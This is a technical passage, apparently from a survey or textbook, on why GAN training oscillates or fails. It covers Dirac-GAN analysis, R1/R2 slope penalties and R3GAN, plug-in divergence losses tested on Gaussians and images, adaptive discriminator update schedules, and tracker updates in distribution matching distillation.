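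Training with finite steps does not converge either. If both parameters are updated at the same time, their distance from the solution grows at every step. Near the solution it grows by a factor of about √(1 + h²/4), where h is the step size. With h = 0.2, that is half a percent per step, and the distance doubles in roughly 140 steps. If the updates alternate, as in ordinary GAN training, the parameters settle into a stable loop that takes about 63 rounds at the same step size. Taking more discriminator steps per generator step changes the speed of the cycle but does not stop it.

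The Dirac-GAN generator overshoots because the discriminator still has the slope it learned when the generator was elsewhere. The same thing happened with the bell-curve generator, whose bound had a slope of 20.1 at m = 0. For the bell curves, the next D-step at m = 0 reduces the slope, because a tilted ratio estimate is wrong for samples spread over the line. In the Dirac-GAN, all the samples at θ = 0 sit at x = 0, where wx = 0 for every w, so the discriminator's objective does not depend on w and a D-step does not correct the slope. When θ is not 0, no best w exists, because a steeper slope always separates the two points better.

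Real images are not single points, but Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same thing can happen in any direction perpendicular to the surface on which the data lie, because the data do not determine the discriminator's slope in that direction. If the data have a little thickness, training converges in theory, but very slowly. With bell curves of standard deviation 0.1, each cycle around the solution reduces the distance from it by only about 3%.

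The non-saturating loss replaces σ(wθ) in the G-step with 1 − σ(wθ). Mescheder and colleagues found that this makes the circle shrink in continuous time. The shrinking is slow, and by a rough calculation, halving a starting distance of 0.1 takes about 190 laps. The Wasserstein GAN doesn't converge either when the number of D-steps per G-step is fixed, because the discriminator's best slope jumps from one extreme to the other when θ changes sign. The common variant WGAN-GP penalises slopes for differing from 1, which favours a non-zero slope even when the generator is perfect.

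### Damping with noise or a gradient penalty

Two changes make the Dirac-GAN converge. One is to add noise to the examples. The other is to subtract (γ/2)w² from the discriminator's objective, a penalty on its slope. Near the solution, the behaviour depends on two numbers λ, the eigenvalues of the linearised updates. Their real part gives the rate at which errors grow or shrink, and their imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. For the original GAN,

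without either change: λ = ±½i

with noise of standard deviation s: λ = −s²/4 ± ½√(s⁴/4 − 1)

with the penalty: λ = −γ/2 ± ½√(γ² − 1).

Any positive s or γ makes the real parts of the eigenvalues negative, so training converges if it starts close enough to the solution and the learning rate is small. The last two formulas agree when γ = s²/2, so with that choice noise and a slope penalty have the same effect close to the solution. The bell curves in this section have s = 1, so when they are trained by small gradient steps with log r̂ = wx, their parameters spiral inwards like those of a Dirac-GAN with γ = ½.

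At γ = 1 the rotation disappears. In the time an unpenalised generator takes to complete one circle, the penalised one covers almost 99% of the distance to the data. A larger penalty slows convergence. At γ = 10, the slower of the two rates falls from 0.5 to 0.025 because the discriminator is too flat to move the generator quickly.

The penalty works by making the ratio estimate less accurate. With γ = 1 and the generator at θ = 1, the best slope is w = −0.40, which gives an estimated ratio of 0.67 at the generated point, where the true ratio is 0. But the best slope now exists for every θ and goes smoothly to zero as the generator reaches the data. The penalty doesn't change the solution, because the true log ratio is flat when q = p.

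*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) applies damping to the generator by penalising it for departing from a running average of its past. In the Dirac-GAN, this also gives every eigenvalue a negative real part, without a penalty on the discriminator.

For general GANs, Mescheder and colleagues proposed two penalties on the slope of s(x), the discriminator's score before the sigmoid:

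R₁ = (γ/2) E_p[‖∇s(x)‖²]

R₂ = (γ/2) E_q[‖∇s(x)‖²].

In the original GAN, s estimates log r, so both penalties act on ∇log r̂, which gives the direction in which the G-step moves samples. R₁ limits the size of this gradient at real examples, and R₂ limits it at generated ones. Both are simplified forms of a penalty that Roth and colleagues derived in 2017 as an approximation to adding noise.

Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with either penalty converges, even when the data and the generator's output lie on low-dimensional surfaces. The theorem is local, so it applies only when training starts near a solution. It also assumes that the generator can match the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any departure from that match.

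They then compared five training methods on four two-dimensional datasets with six network designs. R₁ and R₂ performed about equally, and slightly better than unpenalised training and WGAN-GP. The gap was much larger on images. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on celebrity faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, unpenalised training soon produced only a few kinds of image, while training with R₁ remained stable.

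### R3GAN: both penalties together

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, combined R₁ and R₂ with a different adversarial loss to make a GAN called R3GAN. Its discriminator doesn't judge examples one at a time. It receives a real example x and a generated one y, and training maximises the average of

log σ(s(x) − s(y)).

Jolicoeur-Martineau's relativistic loss still estimates the density ratio. Given two examples a and b, one real and one generated, the odds that a is the real one are p(a)q(b) to q(a)p(b), or r(a)/r(b). The best score is therefore s = log r plus an arbitrary constant, which does not change the slope of s.

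The loss is meant to prevent missing peaks. An ordinary discriminator may separate all real examples from all generated ones with a single boundary, and the generator can then satisfy it by moving every sample just across that boundary, wherever it happens to be nearest. In the relativistic loss, each generated example has to compete with particular real ones. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this removes the bad local minima where the generator misses peaks, but they point out that gradient descent need not find the good solutions. In the Dirac-GAN, the relativistic loss differs from the ordinary one only by a constant, so it circles in the same way. They proved that adding R₁ or R₂ makes it converge locally. (Their appendix omits the square on one term of the eigenvalue formula, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

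They tested the combinations on StackedMNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common kinds of image. A separate classifier counted how many kinds each small generator produced. The last column shows the reverse KL divergence between how often the generator produced each kind and equal frequencies.

| Loss and penalties | Kinds produced | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, R₁ only | training diverged | – |
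| Relativistic, R₁ only | training diverged | – |
| Ordinary, R₁ and R₂ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, R₁ and R₂ | 1,000 | 0.078 |

Under the local theorem, R₁ alone is sufficient for convergence when training starts near a solution. In practice, training with R₁ alone failed at every strength from 0.1 to 100, and each time the discriminator's slope exploded on the generated examples. The Dirac-GAN cannot reproduce this failure because its discriminator is a straight line, whose constant slope makes R₁ and R₂ identical. A deep discriminator can be flat at the real images and very steep away from them, where the generated images lie early in training. Training then starts too far from a solution for the theorem to apply.

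The last two rows also show that training can be stable without the generator covering every kind. The penalties stopped the divergence, but with the ordinary loss the generator still missed 307 of the 1,000 kinds.

On photographs, the new loss mattered mainly because it allowed the use of a better network. Huang and colleagues began with StyleGAN2, a face generator, which had an FID of 7.52 on face photographs at 256 × 256 pixels after a short training run. Removing its special tricks raised the FID to 12.46. The new loss lowered it only to 11.65, and modern network layers then lowered it to 7.05. After full training, R3GAN reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.09 in a single pass, while EDM, a diffusion model that needs 79 passes, scored 2.23. R3GAN's images were somewhat less varied than those of many diffusion models, as measured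 by recall (0.59 against about 0.63). Huang and colleagues did not test it on larger ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation.

Others have since used the same loss at 256 × 256 pixels. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet in one pass, and Lin and colleagues reached 1.94 with a 112-layer generator. Both replaced the exact penalty, which requires differentiating through a gradient, with a finite difference:

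‖∇s(x)‖² ≈ (s(x) − s(x + εn))²/ε²,

where n is random noise and ε is small. On average over the noise, the two sides agree for small ε. Lin and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and applied the penalties to only a quarter of each batch, with no loss of quality. *AgentGarten* (2026) keeps the exact penalties but lowers their cost by training only the last part of the discriminator on top of a frozen network.

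Neither group found the penalties sufficient at this scale. Hyun and colleagues found that larger networks diverged at a learning rate that worked for smaller ones, because each update changed the outputs more, so they reduced the learning rate in proportion to the network's width. They also trained the discriminator to imitate the features of an existing vision model, so the adversarial loss alone does not account for their FID.

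Lin and colleagues report that training diverged when they switched to a standard transformer. They attribute this partly to the fact that the density ratio depends on which images the generator produces and how often, but not on which z produces which image. The generator can therefore keep drifting among equally good assignments of z to images. To address this, they added a penalty on the squared distance between G(z) and z, which favours one assignment, and reduced its weight as training proceeded. In their one-dimensional test, generators trained with this penalty learned the same assignment from different random starts, while ordinary GANs learned different ones.

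## Experiments on what the generator minimises

According to the hand calculations, b-GAN's plug-in loss should move a generator away from the data once enough of its samples have ratios above 1, but Uehara and colleagues obtained recognisable images with it. Experiments on Gaussians and on small photographs largely explain both outcomes. Better image generators replaced these GANs long ago, but the experiments are still the most direct tests of the ratio account.

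### The missing gradient, tested on Gaussians

Yi and colleagues designed a test that separates the effect of an inaccurate ratio from the effect of a missing gradient. Their data follow a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at (0, 0), with variances 1 and 0.89 and covariance 0.8. The generator computes x = μ + sz from a standard normal z, and training adjusts the vector μ and the matrix s. At the start, μ is (1, 1) and the two coordinates of x are independent, each with variance 1.

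Both densities have formulas, so we can compute the exact ratio at every step. In the "full gradient" condition, the derivative of the loss includes the ratio's dependence on μ and s. In the "fixed ratio" condition, the loss uses the exact ratio, but its derivative ignores that dependence, as in a G-step. In the "learned ratio" condition, a small discriminator estimates the ratio and is updated once per round, as in ordinary GAN training. The table shows whether the generator reached the data's distribution.

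| Generator loss, averaged over q | Full gradient | Fixed ratio | Learned ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, −log r | yes | yes | yes |
| KL, r log r | yes | no | no |
| Chi-squared, (r − 1)² | yes | no | no |
| Squared Hellinger, (√r − 1)² | yes | no | no |
| Jensen–Shannon | yes | no | no |
| −r^1.5 | no | yes | yes |

The "full gradient" and "fixed ratio" columns differ only in the missing term, so an inaccurate ratio can't have caused the four failures. The chi-squared loss, which is twice b-GAN's Pearson loss, fails even when every step uses a perfect ratio.

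The last row reverses the pattern. The average of −r^1.5 under q is highest when q = p, so minimising it with the full gradient drives the generator away from the data. With the ratio fixed, the same loss moves samples towards higher ratios. Apart from a constant, it is also the minimax loss for the f-divergence with f(r) = 2r^1.5 − 2, so the envelope theorem applies.

Yi and colleagues report only success or failure, for a single pair of Gaussians. The two Gaussians overlap heavily at the start, with a KL of about 1.6 nats and a reverse KL of about 2.7. Roughly a fifth of the generated samples already have ratios above 1, so the failing losses push many samples the wrong way from the first step. A GAN learning to make photographs starts much further from its data.

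### Where a generator stops when it cannot match the data

Every divergence has the same minimum if the generator can match the data exactly, so testing which divergence a loss follows requires a generator too simple to do so. Poole and colleagues used such a generator to study the non-saturating loss, −E_q[log D].

They first looked for an f that turns this loss into a plug-in estimate. The optimal discriminator is D = r/(1 + r), so

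−log D = log((1 + r)/r) = log(1 + 1/r).

Therefore f(u) = log(1 + 1/u) − log 2, where the constant makes f(1) = 0. Its second derivative, 1/u² − 1/(1 + u)², is always positive, so f is convex and defines a proper divergence.

Poole and colleagues then fitted a single Gaussian to a mixture of two Gaussians in one dimension. Minimising KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a wide curve that covered both peaks. Minimising reverse KL or the new divergence gave a narrower curve that covered only the higher peak. They concluded that the loss used in practice is even more mode-seeking than reverse KL, and that this probably explains why GAN samples often lack variety.

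The f that Poole and colleagues used matches the value of the non-saturating loss but not its gradient, as Shannon and colleagues later pointed out. With m = (p + q)/2, the divergence that Poole and colleagues found equals 2 KL(m‖p) + KL(p‖m), while the loss has the gradient of 2 KL(m‖p) alone. The difference is modest, since the extra term never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The weights that the two gradients give a sample are nearly equal when its density ratio is very low and differ by at most a factor of two when it is high. The qualitative conclusion that the loss behaves much like reverse KL still holds.

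Shannon and colleagues tested the corrected version by training GANs. The data came from an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, the other with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The generator was a single Gaussian with a trainable mean and standard deviation, both starting at 1.8. The discriminator had two hidden layers of 20 units. It was always trained on the original GAN loss and received five updates before each of the 4,000 generator updates. The generator's loss varied between conditions, and its learning rate was twice as high for the minimax loss as for the others.

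Under the minimax loss, the generator settled near the minimum of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Under the non-saturating loss, it settled near the minimum of 2 KL(m‖p), at a different mean and standard deviation. Runs ended in about the same places whether the density ratio was exact or learned. This is good evidence that the two losses have different end points when the generator is too simple to match the data, although it comes from two runs per condition on one problem with two parameters. Shannon and colleagues also trained a generator towards the divergence that Poole and colleagues had derived, and it reached the expected minimum. But they used the correct gradient for that divergence, so the run does not test the plug-in loss.

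Other experiments rule out Jensen–Shannon as the quantity the generator lowers, but they don't rule out every divergence. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) describes a non-saturating GAN that learned a task on which Jensen–Shannon gives no useful gradient. The same loss also kept a large gradient for two widely separated Gaussians. These results had seemed to count against any account based on divergences, but Shannon and colleagues replied that the gradient in the second case is that of 2 KL(m‖p), which keeps growing as the Gaussians move apart.

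### b-GAN's measurements

Uehara and colleagues trained b-GAN on CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 photographs in ten classes) and CelebA (celebrity portraits, reduced to 64 × 64). They capped r̂ at 2 and made four runs of 40,000 epochs for each divergence. "Epochs" probably means single updates here, since 40,000 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would mean processing two billion images.

With the Pearson divergence and a learning rate of 0.00005, learning continued to the end of training. With the KL divergence, it stopped somewhere between the 20,000th and 37,000th epochs, but replacing the plain density ratio with a relative one (α = 0.2) prevented this. With reverse KL, learning stopped even sooner. A learning rate fifty times smaller kept it going, but it was unstable.

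Uehara and colleagues took these results as support for their argument that the Pearson loss estimates ratios more reliably. The results are consistent with that argument but don't isolate the cause. In b-GAN, changing f changes both the discriminator's loss and the generator's, so either change may have stopped the KL runs. The success of the relative ratio suggests that the D-step was the cause, but using the relative ratio also changes the value used in the G-step. A cleaner test would keep the generator's loss fixed and vary only the discriminator's.

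The b-GAN paper shows image samples but gives no numerical score for them. It reports that the ratio estimates approached 1 when the cap was raised from 2 to 5. This is weak evidence that the generator matched the data, because b-GAN's G-step directly pushes r̂ towards 1 and an undertrained discriminator also outputs values near 1. Training a fresh discriminator against the frozen generator, as Arjovsky and Bottou did, would have been more informative.

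To support the claim that the two steps work adversarially, Uehara and colleagues plotted how much each G-step changed the plug-in estimate, for the Pearson and KL divergences. Most G-steps lowered it, as expected, since the estimate is the loss they minimise. The plot does not show whether D-steps raise the estimate, which is the other half of the claim.

The bounds on the Pearson plug-in estimate supply some of the missing information about the D-steps. With a cap of 2, the estimate lies between 0 and 0.5, so it cannot fall by more than 0.5 over a whole run. If the average G-step lowered it by more than about 0.00001, the D-steps must have raised it on average. This would hold even if the generator were getting worse, and it doesn't show what any individual D-step does.

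A different quantity, the discriminator's objective, does show the opposition between the steps. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *GANs beyond divergence minimization*, observed that it was positive or large after training D, and negative or very small after training G. This objective is the variational bound, which the D-step raises and the G-step lowers under the minimax loss. A true divergence is never negative, so a negative value means the G-step has left the bound far too low.

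### Changing the generator's loss on images

The mixture experiment suggests that a different generator loss should change how varied a GAN's images are. To test this on CIFAR-10, Poole and colleagues kept the architecture, the settings and the original discriminator loss, and changed only the generator's plug-in loss. Several of their choices came from the family

f(u) = (u^α − 1 − α(u − 1))/(α(α − 1)),

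in which a lower α makes the divergence more mode-seeking. With α = −3 and α = −1, the samples contained too much green and brown and failed to capture the variety of classes. With α = 0.5 and with KL, they had more varied colours and subjects, and their quality did not visibly drop.

Poole and colleagues judged these results by eye, which they called "a potentially fraught measure of quality". Some colours were heavily over-represented, so the loss probably did change the diversity of the samples. It is less certain that each generator minimised its intended divergence. The table applies the sign rule to their losses. Each entry is the factor that multiplies ∇log r̂ in a sample's movement, and a negative entry means that the sample moves towards lower ratios.

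| Generator loss | r̂ = 0.1 | r̂ = 0.5 | r̂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = −3 | 250 | 1.88 | −0.47 |
| α = −1 | 4.95 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.41 | −1.17 |
| KL, r̂ log r̂ | 0.13 | −0.15 | −3.39 |
| Non-saturating | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When r̂ is small, each of the three α losses moves samples roughly as the true gradient of its divergence would, up to a constant factor, but the KL loss does not. The true gradient of KL has a factor of r, which is always positive, whereas the plug-in version turns negative at r̂ = 0.37. The added variety in the KL samples therefore can't come simply from following the gradient of KL. It may come from the reversed push, which drives samples out of regions that the discriminator already scores as realistic. Uehara and colleagues expected such a push to prevent repeated images, but neither group tested it separately.

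Yi and colleagues compared losses that never change sign. They trained generators on −log D, −log r̂ and −arcsinh(log r̂). The FIDs were 21.30, 20.80 and 21.25 on CIFAR-10, and 20.61, 21.22 and 21.01 on CelebA. The three losses follow different divergences, yet their scores are almost equal, and none has the lowest FID on both datasets. For a flexible generator, the choice among such losses seems to matter little to FID. The comparison did not include a plug-in loss like the one that failed on the Gaussians.

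They also found a simple repair for the minimax loss, which did not produce plausible images in their setup on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The repair adds a constant C to the discriminator's score, but only in the generator's loss:

−log(1 − σ(d + C)) in place of −log(1 − σ(d)), where d = log r̂.

The generator maximises this quantity. After 15 epochs, it produced plausible digits with both C = 3 and C = 5. For a poor sample with D = 0.01, the slope with respect to d is 0.01 without the shift, 0.17 with C = 3 and 0.60 with C = 5.

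Adding C is equivalent to multiplying the ratio by e^C, so the generator learned from a ratio that was deliberately wrong by a factor of about 20 when C = 3 and about 148 when C = 5. This fits the derivation, in which a constant factor changes how fast samples move but not their direction. As C grows, the loss approaches −log r̂ and so follows reverse KL more closely. Yi and colleagues also judged these digits by appearance.

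### Why a plug-in loss can train an image generator

b-GAN is not the only image GAN whose generator aims at r̂ = 1 instead of the highest possible ratio. *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) compares two versions of its loss. In one, the discriminator learns to output 1 on real images and −1 on generated ones, and the generator lowers ½E_q[D²], which is smallest where D = 0 and so r̂ = 1. In the other, the generator aims for the output that marks real images. The two versions performed similarly. Hjelm, Jacob and colleagues (2017), in *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks*, also aimed the generator at the boundary between real and generated. They report good results on CelebA, on photographs of bedrooms and on ImageNet.

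Jolicoeur-Martineau tested such midpoint losses on images and on the Swiss roll, a toy dataset of points along a two-dimensional spiral. On the Swiss roll, losses that pulled the discriminator's output for each generated sample to the midpoint did badly, while most others converged well. On CIFAR-10, the same losses did about as well as the standard ones. The table shows FIDs after 25 epochs with an ordinary discriminator.

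| Generator loss | FID |
|---|---|
| Non-saturating, −log D | 57.66 |
| Minimax, log(1 − D) | 90.46 |
| Distance from D to ½, five versions | 61.34 to 64.70 |
| Distance from D to 1, five versions | 61.97 to 65.82 |

Each score comes from a single run. One of the five distances from D to 1, |log D − log 1|, equals the non-saturating loss, yet it scored 61.97 while the non-saturating loss scored 57.66. Differences of about four points are therefore within the variation between runs. The midpoint losses are indistinguishable from their counterparts that aim at 1, and only the minimax loss differs clearly from the rest.

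Toy data and images probably give different results because r̂ rarely exceeds 1 on generated images, so the reversed push seldom occurs. Uehara and colleagues made this guess about b-GAN. The true ratio averages 1 under q only if the generator's distribution covers the data. If real and generated images lie on thin surfaces that hardly meet, the ratio can be close to zero on almost every generated image, even when the images look good.

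Shannon and colleagues found similar evidence in StyleGAN, which generates high-quality faces. They trained its discriminator a little further with the generator frozen and plotted the scores. The discriminator could easily tell real from generated faces most of the time. A generator can therefore make convincing images even when most of its samples have estimated ratios below 1.

When r̂ is small, the Pearson plug-in loss is also nearly the same as a loss known to work. Expanding it gives

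½(r̂ − 1)² = ½ − r̂ + ½r̂²,

and the last term is negligible. What remains is −r̂ plus a constant, which is the non-saturating f-GAN loss for Pearson. At r̂ = 0.01 the factors on ∇log r̂ are 0.0099 for the plug-in loss and 0.01 for the non-saturating one, compared with 0.0001 for the minimax loss. This agrees with b-GAN's own comparison of the three losses, in which the first two worked and the minimax loss did not. Adam can compensate for gradients that are small everywhere, but not for the way the minimax loss concentrates each update on the few samples with the highest ratios.

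Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed another explanation for the failures on the Swiss roll, that aiming at the midpoint takes too weak a step to keep the discriminator from dominating. This could contribute, but it does not explain the result of the Gaussian test, which used a fixed, exact ratio and no discriminator.

The sign rule predicts that midpoint losses will fall behind late in training if the generator improves enough that r̂ is often above 1 on its samples. The CIFAR-10 comparison cannot confirm or refute this, because it ended after 25 epochs, which Jolicoeur-Martineau considered too few to reach the best results.

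## Experiments on how often to update the discriminator

Each G-step makes the ratio estimate slightly out of date, and D-steps update it. If there are too few D-steps, the generator trains on an outdated estimate. Running too many uses a lot of compute, and an unconstrained discriminator's predictions can become so confident that its gradient is useless.

As a rough model of the lag, suppose each G-step shifts the true ratio by the same amount in the same direction, and each D-step closes a fifth of the gap between the estimate and the truth. After many rounds, the gap left when the generator uses the estimate settles at 4 times the shift from one G-step if there is one D-step per round, 0.49 times with five and 0.12 times with ten. Going from one D-step to five therefore removes most of the lag, while going from five to ten doubles the discriminator's computation and removes little more.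 Lowering the generator's learning rate also reduces the lag, but slows the generator in the same proportion.

### Fixed ratios, separate learning rates and unrolling

The original GAN used one discriminator step per generator step. *Deciding When to Switch* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Wasserstein GAN typically takes several critic steps instead. Extra steps are less risky in a Wasserstein GAN because the limit on the critic's slope keeps it from becoming flat around the generated examples.

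Heusel and colleagues kept one update per network but gave the two networks different learning rates, which they called the two time-scale update rule. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a survey, explains that if the discriminator converges when the generator is fixed, it still converges when the generator changes slowly enough. Under further assumptions, the two networks then converge to a local Nash equilibrium. This result doesn't cover the Dirac-GAN without a penalty, because its discriminator has no best slope to converge to while the generator is away from the data.

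*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) takes a different approach to unstable training and mode collapse. Before each G-step, the algorithm simulates several future D-steps and computes the generator's loss with the resulting discriminator. The generator's gradient then has two parts:

∂V/∂θ + (∂V/∂w′)(dw′/dθ),

where θ stands for the generator's parameters and w′ for the discriminator's parameters after the simulated steps. An ordinary G-step has only the first part. The second accounts for how the discriminator would respond to a change in the generator. The algorithm then discards the simulated steps, so unrolling differs from simply training the discriminator for longer, as *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) explains.

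In the two-outcome example with the Pearson divergence, the bound computed with the old ratio kept falling after the generator's distribution had moved past the data distribution. If the simulated steps ran until the discriminator was optimal, the generator's loss would be the true divergence, which is lowest when the two distributions match.

Unrolling also stops the Dirac-GAN from circling. With the minimax loss, simulating k D-steps of size η adds a pull of ½kηθ towards the data near the solution. A short calculation shows that this damps the rotation exactly as much as adding noise with variance kη to the examples. Five simulated steps of size 0.2 therefore damp it as much as noise with standard deviation 1, whereas five real D-steps only change the speed of the cycle. Unrolling requires more computation, because every G-step has to run the simulated D-steps and differentiate through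 them.

### Letting a statistical test choose the schedule

All these methods fix the schedule before training starts. Kim and colleagues instead use two statistical tests to decide when to switch between the networks.

The test for ending a run of D-steps works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the generator is already close to the data. "Close" means that the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of outcomes, is at most a. In the two-outcome example this distance is 0.1. After each D-step, the algorithm draws new pairs of a real example x and a generated example y, and computes

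S = 4D(x)(1 − D(y))/(1 + a)².

The score is high when the discriminator classifies both examples correctly. If the hypothesis is true, the average of S cannot exceed 1, because the average of D on real examples exceeds its average on generated ones by at most a. The averages of D(x) and 1 − D(y) therefore add up to at most 1 + a, so four times their product is at most (1 + a)².

Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly stakes part of it on S. If the hypothesis is true, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 10 units is at most 10%, no matter how often one checks. When the money reaches 10 units, the algorithm treats the difference found by the discriminator as real and switches to the generator.

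During the G-steps the discriminator stays fixed, and the algorithm bets against the opposite hypothesis, that the discriminator's average output is still higher on real examples by at least b. The score is

S = 4D(y)(1 − D(x))/(1 − b)²,

which is high when the discriminator gets both examples wrong. Enough winnings end the run of G-steps. Kim and colleagues point out that this can happen either because the generator has come close to the data or because the fixed discriminator no longer detects the difference. In both cases the discriminator needs an update.

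The money grows by multiplication, so the average logarithm of S measures how quickly evidence accumulates. For the first test it is

E_p[log D] + E_q[log(1 − D)] + log 4 − 2 log(1 + a).

The first two terms are the original GAN objective V, and the others are constants. Evidence therefore accumulates fastest with the discriminator that is optimal in ordinary training, D = p/(p + q), whose score before the sigmoid is log(p/q). Hinge and Wasserstein critics learn other functions, so the test may need more data to reach a conclusion with them, though it remains valid.

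The guarantee covers false alarms within one run of steps, but it does not show that the resulting schedule trains a better generator. Kim and colleagues draw the test pairs from the training images, so a discriminator that has memorised those images can pass the first test without having learned the density ratio.

### Sixteen Gaussians

Kim and colleagues first tried the adaptive method on 5,000 points from a mixture of 16 narrow Gaussians arranged in a four-by-four grid. The method could update each network 1 to 10 times per round. They compared it with four fixed schedules, each for 6,000 rounds, and judged the results from plots of the generated points.

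| D-steps : G-steps | Original GAN loss | Hinge loss | Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | failed | reasonable | diffuse grid |
| 5:1 | failed | failed | diffuse grid |
| 1:5 | failed | – | severe mode collapse |
| 5:5 | found the peaks | reasonable | partial and distorted |
| Adaptive | all 16 peaks | all 16 peaks | most accurate |

The hinge loss trains the discriminator to separate real from generated examples by a fixed margin, and examples beyond that margin add nothing to the loss. No fixed update schedule worked well for all three losses.

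However, the schedules ran for the same number of rounds, so 5:5 gave each network 30,000 updates and 1:1 gave each only 6,000. The 5:5 schedule may have done better on the original loss because it trained for longer. Comparing 1:1 with 5:1 is fairer, since both gave the generator 6,000 updates. With the hinge loss, 5:1 did worse than 1:1, which is direct evidence that extra D-steps can do harm.

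With the original loss, the adaptive method often updated both networks several times per round during the first 2,000 rounds. Later, the D-phase typically ran to its limit of 10 steps, while the G-phase often ended after a single step. Kim and colleagues consider this consistent with convergence, because the discriminator can hardly distinguish p from q when they are close.

The formula for the first test supports this explanation. The highest possible average log score is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus 2 log(1 + a). For p = (0.6, 0.4), q = (0.5, 0.5) and this experiment's a = 0.01, that is 0.010 − 0.020 = −0.010. The gambler therefore tends to lose money even with the exact density ratio, although the total variation distance between p and q is ten times a.

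But a discriminator that had learned nothing would produce the same pattern. If D is ½ everywhere, S is 1/(1.01)² in the first test, so the money shrinks and the D-phase runs to its limit. In the second test, with b = 0.05, S is 1/(0.95)² ≈ 1.11. One batch of 100 pairs then multiplies the money by about 97, which ends the G-phase after one step. The plots of the generated points suggest convergence in this experiment, but the schedule alone is consistent with both explanations.

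### The schedules on CIFAR-10

For images, Kim and colleagues trained each method for 100,000 generator updates. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of FID over five runs, using the best checkpoint from each run. The original loss here includes the non-saturating loss for the generator.

| Schedule | FID, original loss | FID, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 83.4 ± 6.4 | 80.3 ± 8.5 |
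| 1:1, discriminator's learning rate four times the generator's | 35.0 ± 6.0 | 31.1 ± 5.6 |
| 5:1 | 17.5 ± 0.6 | 13.5 ± 0.3 |
| Adaptive | 15.9 ± 0.4 | 13.2 ± 0.4 |

Changing the ratio of D-steps to generator steps from 1:1 to 5:1 made by far the largest difference. It also raised the number of D-steps from 100,000 to 500,000, so total computation differed greatly between the methods. These results show that extra D-steps helped for a given number of generator updates, but not that they were the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The networks used spectral normalisation, which limits how steep the discriminator can be, so the experiment provides little evidence about the danger of an overconfident discriminator.

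The comparison with separate learning rates is also uneven. That method used one-fifth as many discriminator steps as the 5:1 schedule, and Kim and colleagues tried only one pair of rates.

The adaptive schedule has a modest advantage over 5:1. The four settings tried for each loss were run on the same five random seeds as the final results, which could favour the adaptive schedule. This hardly matters for the original loss, because all four settings scored between 15.6 and 16.0, better than 5:1. With the hinge loss, the four scores ranged from 13.2 to 13.4, so the improvement over 5:1 is no larger than the variation between runs.

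The adaptive method could take up to ten D-steps per G-step, but the experiments didn't include a fixed 10:1 schedule for comparison. If the method settled at 10:1 on images, as it did on the Gaussians, it would have used nearly twice as many D-steps as the 5:1 schedule, and the lower FID might come from the extra D-steps rather than their timing.

### Tracking the generator in distribution matching distillation

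Distribution matching distillation (DMD) also relies on an estimate that goes out of date, in this case an estimate of the score of the generator's output. *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023) introduced the method. It keeps the original diffusion model (the teacher) frozen and updates a second one (the tracker) throughout training to estimate this score.

The original method also needed a regression loss that trained the generator to reproduce particular teacher images from particular noise inputs. Yin, Gharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis*, wanted to remove this loss because preparing the noise–image pairs for SDXL would have taken about 700 days on one A100 processor. Without it, training became unstable and the average brightness of the generated images rose and fell periodically. They attributed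 this to the tracker not adapting quickly enough to changes in the generator, and restored stability by updating the tracker five times per generator update. The table shows the FIDs they reported on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels.

| Training losses | Tracker or discriminator updates per generator update | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference and regression | 1 | 2.62 |
| Score difference only | 1 | 3.48 |
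| Score difference only | 5 | 2.61 |
| Score difference and GAN loss | 5 | 1.51 |
| GAN loss only | 1 | 2.56 |
| GAN loss only | 5 | 2.52 |

The second and third rows differ only in update frequency, so they are some of the clearest evidence that a lagging estimate harms a large generator. The version with five updates also converged much faster than the original DMD and made fewer generator updates, so the benefit did not come from training the generator for longer.

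But the same change made almost no difference when the GAN loss was used alone, in contrast to the large improvement on CIFAR-10. Yin and colleagues started from a trained diffusion model, and their discriminator used that model's internal features, so it may have needed fewer updates to keep up with the generator.

Ten tracker updates gave excellent stability but slowed training considerably. One update with a learning rate five times the generator's worked less well than five updates, probably because a larger step is more affected by the noise in one batch, while five smaller steps average over five batches. The best number of updates also varied between models. Yin and colleagues used ten for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and five for SDXL, and recommended the smallest number that keeps simple image statistics such as brightness stable.

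Recent systems still update the tracker more often than the generator. *Phased DMD* (2025) describes this as common practice and compares DMD's two alternating stages to a GAN. *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) uses five tracker updates per generator update, and *LLaDA-Image* (2026) uses two, with a single network in both roles.

### Attempts to need fewer updates

Tracker updates account for much of the computation in distillation. In *SGMD*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026) reduced them from five to one per generator update while distilling Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video model. To make this work, they changed the generator's loss, including adding a term that pulls each generated video towards the tracker's prediction. This keeps the generator close to what the tracker already models.

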